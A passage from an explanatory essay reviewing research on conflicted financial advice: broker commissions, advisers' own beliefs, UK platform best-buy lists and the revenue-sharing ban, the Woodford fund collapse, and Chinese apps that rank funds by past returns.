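Lower returns in one sales channel may have causes other than commission. *What Do Consumers' Fund Flows Maximize?* (Christoffersen, Evans and Musto, 2013) tests the role of commission more directly, using official filings that show how much of the sales load and other revenue each fund company passed on to brokers. More money went into funds that paid brokers more, and the effect was stronger when the broker was independent of the fund company.

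They then found that funds that gave brokers a larger share of the load later performed worse, but revenue sharing didn't predict poor performance. This difference makes sense if brokers respond to how they are paid. A broker earns a load once, at the sale, whatever happens to the fund afterwards. Revenue sharing usually continues for as long as the client's money stays in the fund, so a broker who sells a bad fund risks losing income. Revenue sharing isn't harmless, though, since Jones and co-authors found that it influenced which funds got onto UK platforms' best-buy lists.

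The expensive funds may have suited their buyers in some way that the data miss. Egan (2019), in *Brokers versus Retail Investors*, avoids this problem by studying products that differ only in price. He found cheap and expensive versions of otherwise identical convertible bonds, which can turn into shares, on sale at the same time. No difference in taste or circumstances can justify buying the expensive version, but brokers typically earned twice as much for selling it. In a 2014 draft, Egan put the extra commission at 1.12 percentage points, or $112 on a $10,000 purchase.

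Investors bought more of the expensive versions of the bonds than of the cheap ones. If the only problem were that people don't shop around, the cheap versions should have sold at least as well. Egan's explanation is that clients find it hard to search for bonds themselves, so they rely on a broker, who is paid to show them the worse one. The study covers bonds, not funds, but it is the clearest evidence that commission can change a recommendation.

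Studies of European bank records found similar results. Reuter and Schoar describe two studies of a Swiss bank in which 1,095 advised clients made 4,297 trades on their adviser's suggestion and 13,133 on their own. The suggested trades did worse than the same clients' own trades and earned more for the bank. Another study found that German banks tended to sell clients shares from the banks' own trading books when those shares were hard to sell elsewhere, and that they then did poorly. The Swiss records end in 2005 and the German ones in 2009, and the EU tightened its rules in November 2007, so these findings may not apply to European banks today.

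### What advisers tell clients with different portfolios

None of these studies shows what the adviser said. To find out, Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar (2012), in *The Market for Financial Advice*, sent trained actors to real US advisers, posing as new clients. Each had one of four portfolios, chosen at random:

- Shares in a single company, the client's employer. This is dangerously concentrated, and an adviser who fixes it also earns fees.
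- Funds picked for their recent returns. The habit is bad for the client, but it gives the adviser reasons to keep trading.
- A diversified set of low-cost index funds. There is little to improve and little to earn without changing it.
- Certificates of deposit (fixed-term bank savings), with a wish to take more risk. This was the control group.

Advisers usually corrected the client's mistake when doing so would bring in fees. They told holders of employer shares to diversify, which was good advice. But they encouraged clients who chased returns to continue, and tried to move holders of index funds into actively managed funds with higher fees. They also seemed to treat women worse. Schoar told Institutional Investor, in *Retail Investors Often Get Biased Financial Advice, Study Finds*, that a second round of visits in 2014 and 2015 supported the original results.

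A first meeting may not be typical, because an adviser who wants to win a client has reason to agree with them. Even so, early advice can matter for years. In an Australian experiment that Reuter and Schoar review, clients were more willing to follow an adviser's conflicted advice later if the adviser had given good advice on an easy question at the first meeting.

The audit also does not establish the adviser's motive, because an adviser who sincerely believes that good managers beat the market would tell a client to sell index funds too.

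### Do advisers believe their own advice?

Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero (2018), in *The Misguided Beliefs of Financial Advisors*, used trading records that two Canadian firms supplied for 3,276 advisers and 488,263 clients from 1999 to 2013. Unusually, the records included the advisers' own investments. The advisers earned commission, had no fiduciary duty and could sell funds from any company. If they recommended worse funds out of greed, they should have bought better ones for themselves.

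| | Clients | Advisers |
|---|---|---|
| Average expense ratio | 2.36% | 2.43% |
| Share of money in index and target-date funds | 1.5% | 1.2% |
| Average rank of purchased funds by past-year return (100 = best) | 60 | 63 |
| Yearly turnover in ordinary taxable accounts | 34% | 52% |
| Risk-adjusted return after all fees | −3.2% a year | −3.0% a year |

The advisers made the same mistakes as their clients, and slightly more of them. The last row includes the commission that advisers collected on their own purchases, without which they would have done worse than the clients.

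Records of clients whose adviser died, retired or left the industry show that clients copied their advisers. Before the switch, the current adviser bought the same fund within a month of about 5% of a client's purchases, compared with 1% for the future adviser. After the switch, the overlap with the new adviser rose more than fourfold. Most of these clients hadn't picked the new adviser, since firms usually handed an adviser's whole client list to one successor.

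Linnainmaa and colleagues found evidence against the idea that advisers hold bad funds for show, to persuade clients to buy them too. More than 400 advisers stopped advising during the period, and most kept their accounts. They went on buying actively managed funds that were just as expensive for their type, although they chased returns a little less. Advisers with more of their own money at stake invested more like their clients, whereas advisers holding funds for show should have invested less like them. The funds that advisers bought only for themselves were also worse than those they shared with clients. Advisers would have earned about 0.75% a year more by copying their clients' portfolios exactly.

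In the model, this kind of adviser has the wrong value for q. They think fund A is a good fit when it isn't, and recommend it even if the two commissions are equal. Banning commission wouldn't change that. Training or stricter licensing might, though Linnainmaa and colleagues point out that regulators would then have to define good advice.

This strongly challenges the view that advisers knowingly exploit their clients, but it is a weaker defence of commission than it seems. An earlier draft, *Costly Financial Advice* (2015), put more weight on conflicts of interest and reported that advisers sometimes make trades that benefit only themselves. The 2018 version doesn't rule out such conflicts. It covers two firms in one country, and Canadian financial firms gave Previtero financial support for the research.

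A bigger problem is that commission can influence who becomes an adviser and who stays one. Someone who believes in index funds will sell few expensive active ones, earn little commission, and probably find other work. Those who remain can sincerely believe in the funds they sell. The Canadian data don't test this directly, but advisers who bought costly, undiversified funds had, if anything, more clients than their peers. Sincere belief doesn't easily explain what Egan's brokers did, though, because nobody who compared the two versions of a bond could think the more expensive one was better.

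### Is conflicted advice better than none?

The studies of broker-sold funds compare them with funds that other investors chose themselves. Chalmers and Reuter (2020), in *Is conflicted investment advice better than no advice?*, argue that this is the wrong comparison if people who go to brokers would have invested badly alone. They studied the retirement plan of Oregon's public universities, where employees could choose among four providers, one of which offered personal meetings with brokers. Employees who chose that provider tended to be younger, lower paid and less educated, and seldom worked in business or economics departments.

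Chalmers and Reuter used such traits to predict who would want a broker. They then compared people with high predicted demand who had used the provider that offered brokers with similar people who hadn't. The broker clients' portfolios had a market beta about 0.5 higher. Beta measures how strongly a portfolio moves with the stock market, where 1 means one for one and 0 means not at all. Many of the others had left their money in the plan's default, a money market fund, which is safe but earns little over a career.

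Brokers got nervous or inexperienced savers into shares, but also put them in funds with higher fees. Suppose shares earn 5 percentage points a year more than cash on average, and the broker's funds cost 1 point a year more than a money market fund. Raising a client's beta by 0.5 then adds an average of 2.5 points a year, or 1.5 points after the extra cost, in return for more risk.

The plan then stopped offering brokers to new employees, but they could choose a target-date fund, which holds shares and bonds and shifts toward bonds as the saver's retirement year approaches. Most people who would previously have gone to a broker chose these funds. Their portfolios had about as much market risk as those of the broker clients and earned significantly more after fees. In the example above, the client earned 1.5 points more than cash but would trail a cheap fund with the same risk by the extra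 cost of the broker's funds.

The study covers one employer, whose default option was unusually poor by today's standards. Target-date funds have since become the most common default in American workplace plans, so it is harder to justify paying a broker to get people in those plans into shares. Outside workplace plans, Reuter and Schoar note, the default is usually not to invest at all. For those savers, it is still relevant to compare a broker's advice with no advice.

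There is little evidence on what happens to people who lose access to advice. Reuter and Schoar describe a natural experiment from 2001, when five Canadian provinces imposed stricter requirements on advisers who sold mutual funds. The share of households using an adviser fell by 3 percentage points, from 35%, and the share owning any mutual funds fell by 2.3 points. Many of the households that lost an adviser seem to have stopped holding funds. Households that kept their advisers didn't change how much risk they took. Nobody has measured whether the remaining advisers got better, so the overall effect on investors is unknown.

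### Paying for reassurance

Some economists think the main service advisers sell is helping people to take risk. In a 2015 model by Gennaioli, Shleifer and Vishny, which Reuter and Schoar summarise, unsophisticated investors are too anxious to own shares alone and will do so only with someone they trust. An investor who would otherwise hold cash might pay a trusted adviser 2% a year to invest in shares that earn 5 points more than cash, and come out 3 points ahead. In the model, the adviser doesn't need to beat the market for the investor to gain, and the investor trails an index by the amount of the fee.

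Some evidence suggests that advisers lead clients to take more risk, which raises expected returns. *Retail Financial Advice* (Foerster, Linnainmaa and colleagues, 2014) found this effect in Canada. After the financier Bernard Madoff's fraud came to light in 2008, residents of the US communities it hit hardest were more likely to move money from investment advisers to bank savings accounts.

But each of those advisers gave clients similar portfolios, whatever the clients' age or risk tolerance. In a later version of the study, according to Reuter and Schoar, moving from an adviser at the 25th percentile to one at the 75th raised the share of a client's money in risky assets by 20 percentage points. If advisers are selling reassurance, how much of it a client gets depends heavily on which adviser they happen to meet.

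Chang and Szydlowski go further in *The Market for Conflicted Advice*, arguing that banning conflicted fees would give clients better information but leave them no better off. The clients in their model are rational, know that the advice is biased and go to an adviser only if it beats their alternative. Teaching the least informed clients about finance helps everyone in the model, because advisers then have to offer better information to keep those clients. The conclusion depends on clients knowing what they're buying, and the European survey suggests that many don't.

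In their 2024 review, Reuter and Schoar accept that conflicts of interest do harm, but think researchers have paid too little attention to the cost of giving advice, the mistaken beliefs of advisers and clients, and what clients would do without advice. The people with the least financial knowledge have the most to gain from advice and are also the least able to recognise when it is bad. Reuter and Schoar also see a place for stronger duties on advisers, citing evidence from US annuity sales that a fiduciary standard raised buyers' returns.

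Recent Australian results also complicate the case against advisers. A 2024 study by Edelen, Fong and Han, which the review covers, found that advised clients earned more and were better diversified than people who invested by themselves, though they held more of their money in Australian assets. After Australia required clearer fee statements and made clients confirm every two years that they still wanted advice, the more sophisticated clients tended to leave, presumably because they could manage without an adviser. Many of the less sophisticated clients lost their adviser because they never answered the letter asking them to confirm.

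Investors can also get help staying calm without paying commission. When Covid hit the markets in the first quarter of 2020, Americans whose retirement savings were in a target-date fund or managed account were significantly less likely to change their portfolios than those who managed their own.

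## Are platforms' expert lists of recommended funds biased, and do they help?

A client who pays a broker may be buying reassurance as well as funds, so poor returns alone don't prove that the advice was bad value. A platform's best-buy list comes without that service, and clients choose their own funds. Researchers can therefore compare the recommended funds with others on the same website without guessing what else clients were paying for.

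The main study of these lists, which Jones wrote with Gordon Cookson, Tim Jenkinson and Jose Vicente Martinez, uses confidential records that the FCA collected from Britain's largest do-it-yourself platforms. For three platforms, the records show which funds were listed each month from 2006 to 2015 and what each fund company paid the platform. For two of the three, they also show how much client money went into and out of each fund. Researchers can't easily do the same in the US, because many brokers there also run platforms and their data don't separate the two businesses.

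The researchers had to keep the three platforms anonymous, but Hargreaves Lansdown must be one of them, because together they had more than half the market. Hargreaves Lansdown had 36%, and its nearest rivals had about 10% each.

On average, a platform offered 1,595 funds and recommended 111 of them. Until 2014, clients paid a single annual fee to the fund manager, who typically passed 0.5% to 0.75% of the client's investment to the platform each year. These payments varied from fund to fund. Clients couldn't see the amounts, and many didn't know about the payments.

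### Which funds got onto the lists

The listed funds looked better than the rest. They cost clients 1.46% a year on average, including platform charges, against 1.56% for the others. Their returns over the previous three years put them at the 63rd percentile, against the 49th for the others. Morningstar's analysts had given 60% of them a gold, silver or bronze rating, compared with 14% of the others. Those ratings are the analysts' opinion of a fund's prospects, while Morningstar's better-known star ratings are based on past returns.

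To separate bias from quality, Jones and co-authors estimated two probabilities for each fund: the chance *a* that a platform adds it to the list in a given month, and the chance *d* that the platform removes it once it is there. They held past returns, costs, size, age, volatility and Morningstar's ratings constant. Together, *a* and *d* determine what proportion *s* of a given type of fund ends up on the list in the long run, because the list settles when as many funds join as leave:

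(1 − s) × a = s × d, so s = a ÷ (a + d)

| Type of fund | Monthly chance of joining (a) | Monthly chance of removal (d) | Long-run proportion listed (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own-brand fund | 0.31% | 1.81% | 14.6% |
| Identical fund from another company | 0.11% | 2.70% | 3.9% |
| Fund making its actual payment to the platform | 0.11% | 2.65% | 4.2% |
| Same fund paying 42 basis points more | 0.19% | 2.87% | 6.4% |

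(The monthly figures are rounded, so they don't reproduce the last column exactly.)

The 14.6% is the proportion of a platform's own-brand funds that would be on its list, not their share of the list. A platform had only about 28 own-brand funds, so the bias adds roughly three of them to a list of a hundred or so. Those three funds gain a large advantage, but they are a small part of what a client sees.

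Payments could affect many more funds. The 42 basis points are the gap between the 2% of funds that paid platforms the most, typically 1.02% of the client's money a year, and the rest, which paid 0.60%. On a £10,000 investment, that is £102 a year compared with £60. Higher payments made a fund more likely to join the list but had no clear effect on whether it stayed. Among funds that paid platforms the same rate, those that cost clients more were less likely to be added.

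Jones and co-authors tested whether platforms recommended these funds for merits that the researchers' data missed. They ran the same model on Morningstar's ratings, because Morningstar's analysts work in much the same way as the platforms' staff but have no reason to favour funds that belong to a platform or pay it well. Such funds were no more likely to get a good Morningstar rating. Platform staff might still know things about their own company's funds that outsiders can't, but in the 2017 version of the study, own-brand funds on the lists later did no better than other funds of the same type.

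### Clients noticed one bias and missed the other

While a fund was on a platform's list, it took in about £860,000 a month more through that platform than it otherwise would have, which was 0.16% of the fund's total assets each month, or 1.9% a year. If every do-it-yourself platform had listed the same fund, the extra money would have come to between 10% and 14% of its assets a year. The effect began in the month the fund was listed. When a platform dropped a fund, clients took money out, and flows fell below their pre-listing level.

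Being on a platform's recommended list had a bigger effect on clients' purchases than a five-star Morningstar rating, and Morningstar's analyst ratings had no significant effect of their own. So even when a platform and Morningstar agreed about a fund, clients were acting on the platform's list.

Clients seem to have been more sceptical when a platform recommended its own funds, whose names usually reveal the conflict of interest. Before the ban on revenue sharing, a recommendation brought in about £830,000 a month if the fund came from another company, but only £180,000 if it was the platform's own. Over the whole period, the effect of listing an own-brand fund was close to zero.

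Clients made no such allowance for revenue sharing, because they couldn't see the payments. A recommendation brought in about £620,000 a month for one of the funds that paid platforms the most, which is not significantly different from the £830,000 for an ordinary fund. As a percentage of the fund's assets, the inflow was no lower.

Even when a bias is visible, investors may not undo it if they have few funds to choose from. Jones and co-authors contrast their result with an earlier study of American workplace retirement plans, in which savers didn't undo a similar bias towards the funds of the company running the plan. Those plans offered about 13 funds on average, about five of them own-brand, whereas a British platform client who distrusted an own-brand fund had more than 1,500 others to choose from.

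Fund companies that paid more also attracted more money whether or not their funds were on the list. The study doesn't establish why, but platforms may have advertised those funds or displayed them more prominently on their websites.

### Did the listed funds earn more?

Listed funds beat their benchmarks by 0.08% a year and unlisted funds trailed theirs by 0.86%, but only the gap of 0.94 points between the two groups is statistically significant. The margin of error on the 0.08% is well over one percentage point either way, so it can't show whether the average listed fund did better or worse than a cheap index fund. The gap can be measured more precisely because the two groups had good and bad years together. It shrinks to 0.60 points when each listed fund is compared with unlisted funds of the same type, and is 0.80 points after a further adjustment for risk. Clients who held listed funds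 for five years, whether or not the platform still recommended them, would have kept most of that advantage.

Much of the lists' value overlapped with Morningstar's ratings. The next table shows by how much funds beat comparable funds without the same recommendation, per year and adjusted for risk:

| Who recommended the fund | Held while recommended | Held for five years |
|---|---|---|
| Platform and Morningstar | 1.29% | 1.21% |
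| Platform only | 0.34% (not significant) | −0.16% (not significant) |
| Morningstar only | 0.70% | 0.84% |

When the platforms' staff disagreed with Morningstar, the funds they picked were no better than the ones they passed over. Jones and co-authors attribute this to conflicts of interest, because the conflicted funds were concentrated among these picks. Own-brand funds made up 5.4% of the picks, against 1.7% of comparable unlisted funds. The picks also paid the platforms 9 basis points more than comparable funds did, while the difference was 3 basis points for funds that only Morningstar recommended.

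The explanation is plausible but incomplete. Own-brand funds were only about one in eighteen of the platform-only picks, too few to lower the average much. The 2017 version of the study found that listed funds beat unlisted ones over five years whether they paid the platform a lot or a little. The platforms' analysts may also have had little skill beyond what they shared with Morningstar's. The best evidence against that is what happened when the payments stopped.

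### What changed when Britain banned the payments

The UK's Retail Distribution Review, which reformed how investors pay for advice and distribution, ended revenue sharing on new platform investments in April 2014 and on existing ones by April 2016. A platform now earns the same percentage from its clients whichever funds they choose.

The total cost of a new investment, including the new platform charge, fell by 33 basis points on average, or £33 a year on £10,000. Platforms gave up 18 of those basis points and fund managers 15. For funds on sale both before and after the change, the cost fell by 26 basis points. The funds that platforms added cost 55 basis points less than the ones they dropped. The "kickbacks" model of Stoughton, Wu and Zechner predicts this fall in cost.

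Part of the fall may have other causes. The study compares costs before and after the ban, and has no similar market that kept the old rules to compare them with. Across all the UK funds in the data, including those the platforms didn't sell, costs fell by 17 basis points on a rougher measure. Jones and co-authors found no long-term trend that would explain the drop on the platforms. Existing clients didn't benefit straight away, because their money could stay in the older, more expensive versions of the funds until 2016.

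The lists also became more informative. After the ban, funds recommended by platforms but not by Morningstar beat comparable funds by 0.81% a year. New additions to the lists had, on average, paid the platforms less under the old system than the funds they replaced. If the analysts had just lacked skill, the picks Morningstar didn't share shouldn't have improved as soon as the payments ended. However, this evidence covers less than two years, a short time for judging fund picking.

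The platforms' preference for their own funds was too weak to distinguish from chance before the ban, but strong after it. The lists shrank from 103 funds in 2013 to 61 in 2015 as platforms cut other companies' funds. The proportion of other companies' funds that were on the lists fell from about 7% before the ban to under 4% after it, while the proportion of own-brand funds stayed at 11% or 12%. Jones and co-authors suggest that recommending other companies' funds became less attractive once those companies could no longer pay for it. The ban removed a conflict of interest that clients couldn't see, and clients had already learned to discount the remaining one, the platforms' preference for their own funds.

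### The Woodford fund

The study's data end in 2015, when Britain's largest platform, Hargreaves Lansdown, was already recommending a fund that would collapse in 2019. Neil Woodford, a well-known British fund manager, launched the Woodford Equity Income Fund in May 2014. Hargreaves Lansdown promoted it before the launch and kept it on its best-buy list (the Wealth 150, later the Wealth 50) for as long as the fund was open.

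The fund did well at first, but its returns fell behind from the second half of 2017 and investors began to leave. According to the FCA, its value dropped from £10.1 billion in May 2017 to £3.6 billion shortly before it suspended withdrawals in June 2019. To pay those who left, Woodford's company mostly sold the shares that were easy to sell. By the end it could have sold only 8% of the portfolio within seven days, although investors were entitled to their money within four days. About 300,000 Hargreaves Lansdown clients had money stuck in the fund, as Professional Adviser reported in *HL outlines Wealth 50 overhaul after Woodford saga*.

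In late 2024 the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between British consumers and financial firms, looked at the platform's part in this in *DRN-5160936*. A client, Mr J, complained that the fund's place on the list had persuaded him to keep his money there and buy more, most recently in March 2019. Notes of the platform's meetings with Woodford's company show that the platform had worried for years about the fund's growing holdings of small and unlisted companies. By 2016 it knew that large withdrawals would make the problem worse. It had published many of these concerns, though not all, and in January 2019 it told clients, "We could be wrong. If we are we'll put our hands up."

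The ombudsman rejected the complaint. The platform's statements had to be clear, fair and not misleading, and its good opinion of the fund had to be genuine. The ombudsman decided that the platform met both requirements, and that Mr J shouldn't have relied on the list alone while ignoring the warnings published with it.

This tests whether a list is honest, and an honest list can still be bad for the people who use it. The Canadian advisers who bought poor funds for themselves would also pass the test. The flow figures suggest that many clients rely on the list alone, since their money moves in the month a fund is listed.

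Mr J also argued that the platform had a conflict of interest, because funds run by Hargreaves Lansdown held large stakes in Woodford's. The ombudsman wasn't persuaded, reasoning that those funds wouldn't have stayed invested if the company had lost faith. But when a platform drops a fund, clients sell. If hundreds of thousands of them hold a fund full of shares that are hard to sell, dropping it could cause the collapse that the platform fears, and the platform's own funds would lose money as well. A recommendation therefore becomes harder to withdraw as more clients follow it, a problem that the study's two measures of conflict don't capture.

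Investors have recovered some of their losses from Link Fund Solutions, which was legally responsible for running the fund. The High Court approved a compensation scheme of up to £230 million in February 2024, as Baxter-Derrington reported in *Woodford scheme of arrangement sanctioned by High Court*. In August 2025 the FCA announced that it had decided to fine Woodford £5.9 million and his company £40 million, and to ban him from managing funds for ordinary investors. Both have taken the case to a tribunal, so the findings are provisional, and Woodford was still contesting them in June 2026, according to Sky News' *Neil Woodford facing City watchdog injunction* (2026). That month the FCA also went to court to stop a subscription service he had co-founded, alleging that the service gives investment advice without authorisation, as the law firm Mishcon de Reya explains in *Sharing views or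 providing regulated investment advice?* (2026).

A separate group claim against Hargreaves Lansdown had 8,300 members by March 2025 and was expected to exceed £200 million, according to Portfolio Adviser's *RGL bolsters group claim against Hargreaves Lansdown over Woodford*. The claimants say the Woodford fund stayed on the platform's list long after the platform should have known it was failing. They also want the returns they would have earned elsewhere, as City AM reported in *Woodford investors join case against Hargreaves Lansdown*. In October 2025, when the court had not yet ruled, the platform denied the claim and said clients are responsible for their own decisions, according to Beaver (2025), in *Hargreaves Defends Keeping Woodford Fund On Wealth List*.

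### How far the results apply to today's lists

The bias towards funds that shared more revenue can't persist in the same form on British platforms, because the payments are illegal. The evidence for it is more relevant to platforms in countries that still allow the payments, especially where clients can't see the amounts. Fund companies can also compete for a place on a list in other ways, such as by offering discounts. Hargreaves Lansdown used to publish a list of funds, the Wealth 150+, on which it had negotiated lower charges for its clients, according to its wording in the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-4775466*. Such discounts save clients money, but they also give the platform an offer that its rivals lack, which could bias its choice of funds.

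The bias towards platforms' own funds is the more likely of the two to persist in Britain, though not on every platform. Seven of the ten largest do-it-yourself platforms had their own funds when Jones and co-authors wrote, but Hargreaves Lansdown now excludes its own funds from its recommended list.

The return figures are the hardest findings to apply to today's lists. They end in 2015, when Woodford's fund was still doing well, and they weight every listed fund equally, however much client money it held. A client who spread money evenly over a hundred recommended funds would have earned roughly the average, but most people buy only a few, often the ones the platform promotes hardest. The lists have also become much shorter since 2006, so a mistake affects a larger share of the people who use them, even if the average pick is as good as before.

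## What happens when a platform ranks funds by past returns?

A platform's staff choose the funds on a best-buy list, and revenue sharing and own-brand funds can distort their judgement. A ranking by past returns avoids that problem, because anyone can check the order and a fund company can't pay for a higher place. But when millions of people see the same ranking, much of their money can go to the same few funds, and fund managers may start to aim for the top of the list. The best evidence comes from China, where apps that rank funds this way grew from nothing to a large share of the market in a few years.

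### How Chinese funds moved onto the apps

Until 2012, Chinese savers bought funds from banks, brokers or the fund companies themselves. In February of that year, the China Securities Regulatory Commission let independent technology firms sell funds too. By 2018 there were 115 of these platforms, and they made 42% of fund sales through intermediaries. Tiantian and Ant had about 80% of the platforms' business.

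The apps looked much alike. A user could tap once or twice to reach a list of all the funds of one type, usually ranked by return over the previous 12 months, with 8 to 12 funds on the first screen. Different apps showed the same funds at the top on the same day, partly because the CSRC, to prevent abuse, let platforms rank funds only by measures taken directly from the funds' own documents.

Hong, Lu and Pan (2025), in *Fintech Platforms and Mutual Fund Distribution*, studied what this did to the whole market. Their last public draft, Hong, Lu and Pan (2023), has nearly the same abstract as the published article and contains detailed results. They measured the flow into each fund in each quarter:

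flow = (assets at the end − assets at the start × (1 + return)) ÷ assets at the start

A fund's flow is the net new money it receives as a share of its starting assets, so a fund that starts with 100 million yuan, earns 10% and ends with 130 million has a flow of 20%. When actively managed funds are sorted into tenths by their return over the previous 12 months, Chinese equity funds in the top tenth had an average flow of 3.03% a quarter in 2008–2012 and 20.84% in 2013–2017. In the US, the average for the top tenth was about 6% in both periods.

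These figures changed a little between drafts. Hong, Lu and Pan (2021) reported a rise from 1.88% to 19.65%, and an early summary, VoxChina's *The Economic Impact of Distributing Financial Products on Third-Party Online Platforms*, reported one from 2.55% to 19.18%. Mixed funds, which hold both shares and bonds, show a smaller rise, from 3.84% to 13.21% in the 2023 draft. Bond funds, which mostly belong to institutions, show no clear change.

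### Separating the apps from everything else that changed

Much else happened in China after 2012, including a stock market boom and crash in 2015, so a simple before-and-after comparison proves little. But funds joined the platforms at different dates. None of the actively managed funds was on the biggest platforms in the spring of 2012, 60% were a year later and about 80% were by 2014. For a while, some top-ranked funds were on the apps and others weren't. This let Hong and colleagues compare the same fund before and after it joined, using funds that hadn't yet joined to allow for changes across the market. In simplified form, their model is:

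flow = a × top + b × platform + c × (top × platform) + fund effect + quarter effect

Here *top* is 1 for a fund in the top tenth and 0 otherwise, and *platform* is 1 once the fund is on sale through Tiantian or Ant. The coefficient *c* is the extra flow that a top fund receives because it is on the apps. For equity funds, *a* was 6.6 percentage points a quarter and *c* was 14.2, so being in the top tenth added 6.6 points to the flow of a fund outside the platforms and 20.8 points to the flow of one on them. For mixed funds, *c* was 17.0.

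Funds chose when to join, which could bias the comparison. Smaller funds and those not owned by banks tended to join early, but past returns didn't predict when a fund joined. A bigger problem is that funds joined so quickly that few were left to compare with after 2014. When Hong and colleagues allowed for a market-wide rise in performance chasing (buying funds because of their recent returns) after 2012, their estimate for equity and mixed funds together fell from 16.8 points to 10.3.

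The researchers also ran 1,000 random shuffles of which funds were labelled as being on the platforms. The real estimate was larger than 99.8% of the shuffled estimates for mixed funds, but only 94.9% for equity funds, just short of the usual 95% standard. The apps very probably increased performance chasing, but the size of the increase is less certain than the headline figures suggest.

Howbuy, one of the five largest platforms, gave the researchers its data for 2015 to 2018. The top tenth of equity funds received 49.37% of purchases on Howbuy and 37.61% in the market as a whole. Before the platforms existed, the market-wide figure was 23.79%. People who like to chase returns may already have preferred apps, so the app may not explain the whole gap between Howbuy and the market.

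### The first screen

If the display itself steers people, the extra money should go mainly to funds that users see without scrolling. The 2023 draft has these results for equity funds, as percentage points of quarterly flow compared with funds ranked below 50th:

| Place in the 12-month ranking | Extra flow before joining | Further flow after joining |
|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 6.8 | 30.0 |
| 11–30 | 4.7 | 12.2 |
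| 31–50 | 1.3 | 9.2 |

In Britain, a fund would have gained 10% to 14% of its assets in a year if every do-it-yourself platform had put it on its best-buy list. A place on the first screen in China brought in twice that share in one quarter.

Drafts of the paper by Hong and colleagues differ on where the effect is concentrated. The 2021 draft reports that a screen shows 6 to 10 funds and that the effect is strongest in the top 6. The 2023 draft reports 8 to 12 funds per screen and the strongest effect in the top 12. Users can scroll and phones differ, so there is no sharp cut-off.

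Several other tests suggest that investors were responding to the rankings the apps displayed. The apps usually sorted funds by 12-month return, and for equity funds that ranking explained new money much better than a 9-month or 15-month ranking did. For mixed funds, 6-month and 9-month rankings did nearly as well. Risk-adjusted rankings, which the apps didn't show, also explained less. A fund's rank within its own company, which the apps didn't show either, mattered no more after the fund joined the platforms than before. The 2021 draft reported that this rank became less important, which would mean that fund companies were losing influence over customers, but the later draft doesn't support that. Among equity funds in the top 10, joining the platforms added 20.8 points of flow from individuals and 6.5 from institutions, which have their own research.

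### Managers play to the list

A fund company earns a percentage of the money it manages, so the new flows changed how much it gained from a good ranking. After 2013, an equity fund in the third-best tenth could expect about 11 points more flow a quarter if it moved up one tenth, but only about 4 points less if it moved down one. This difference gave fund companies an incentive to take more risk.

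Hong and colleagues looked at funds whose returns over nine months were in the top tenth, which gave them a chance of a high place in the 12-month ranking, and measured how volatile they were over the next three months. Before funds joined the platforms, those near the top were no more volatile than others. After funds joined, the annual volatility of those near the top rose relative to other funds, by 1.4 percentage points for equity funds and 1.7 for mixed funds. The effect was strongest for mixed funds in the top 10, whose daily volatility rose by 0.24 percentage points. A typical mixed fund's daily volatility was about 1%.

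Most of the added risk was market risk, which a manager can raise without any skill, such as by moving money from bonds into shares. In a rising market, this moves a fund up a ranking that ignores risk. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that the average effect is not large. The finance professor Wenxi Jiang made the same point in *Discussion of “FinTech Platforms and Mutual fund Distribution”* (Jiang, 2021) and questioned how much the flows into winning funds matter.

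### Robinhood's list of "Top Movers"

Researchers could use a list on the American share-trading app Robinhood to test whether display alone affects what people buy. The list showed the 20 stocks whose prices had changed most since the previous day's close, with rises and falls mixed together. Most financial websites list gainers and losers separately and make the gainers easier to find. Barber, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Attention-Induced Trading and Returns*, found that Robinhood users bought both extreme gainers and extreme losers heavily, while other individual investors preferred the gainers.

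Only companies worth more than $300 million could appear on the app's list, which allowed a sharper test. Users were more likely to buy listed stocks worth $300 million to $350 million than stocks worth $250 million to $300 million whose prices had moved just as much. Companies on either side of the cutoff are otherwise similar, so this is strong evidence that the list caused the extra purchases.

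Robinhood's customers also concentrated their buying in fewer stocks. Ten stocks accounted for 35% of their net buying each day, against 24% for individual investors in general. Barber and colleagues examined the stocks whose number of Robinhood owners grew fastest each day, about 4,900 cases between May 2018 and August 2020. These stocks earned 4.7% less than expected over the next 20 trading days. In the 45 cases where the number of owners rose by at least 750% in a day, the shortfall was 19.6%.

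Those losses followed buying frenzies of all kinds, not only those caused by the list. About 73% of the frenzies coincided with a rush by individual investors generally, and the losses occurred only in companies worth less than $1 billion. Robinhood users as a whole didn't do reliably worse than the market.

Ranking funds by past returns should be less dangerous than ranking shares that way. A rush of buyers pushes up a small company's share price, and those who buy late lose money when it falls back. But a mutual fund issues new shares at the value of its holdings, so its buyers don't bid up the price directly. The harm comes more slowly, from managers taking more risk or funds growing too big to invest well.

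### Could lower costs make up for it?

The apps gave savers more choice and lower charges. The main platforms offered about 80% of actively managed funds, while the typical bank offered about 20%. Tiantian and Ant also cut funds' purchase charges by 90%. On a fund with a 1.5% charge, a saver investing 10,000 yuan paid 15 yuan instead of 150.

Performance chasing increased in China, perhaps because the apps also attracted beginners. In theory, easier searching could have reduced it by letting people consider more funds than just the most conspicuous winners. To see whether lower purchase fees were responsible for the increase, Hong and colleagues compared funds that had charged high fees with funds that had charged low ones. Joining the platforms brought similar gains to top-10 funds in both groups, 30.5 and 26.7 points, which suggests that lower fees weren't the main cause. Their evidence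 on easier searching is less clear. Top-10 funds from small companies, which had been harder to find, gained 39 points, against 17 for those from large companies, so some of the money probably came from people discovering funds they hadn't known about.

Funds in the top tenth did no better than others over the following year, before or after the platforms arrived. After joining the platforms, top equity funds had lower Sharpe ratios, but mixed funds didn't. Hong and colleagues call these results inconclusive because the period is short.

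On these figures, the app probably benefited investors who would otherwise have bought a similar fund from a bank and who held what they bought. They saved 1.35% of the purchase in fees, and the popular funds weren't noticeably worse on average. The advantage disappears for people who trade often. Moving the whole sum into a new fund every month costs 1.8% a year even at the discounted rate, before any charge for selling. Separate experiments test how individual investors fare when they follow such lists.

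### What China has changed since

Regulators have tried to make short-term returns less prominent. The CSRC's rules on fund advertising, *公开募集证券投资基金宣传推介材料管理暂行规定* (2022), require any past performance shown to cover more than six months and appear beside the fund's benchmark, and funds over five years old must include their last five full calendar years. A 12-month figure still meets the six-month requirement. Since May 2026, funds' regular reports have also had to include returns over longer periods, such as seven years, according to *证监会发布公募基金信披新规* (2026) from the Chinese news site Huanqiu.

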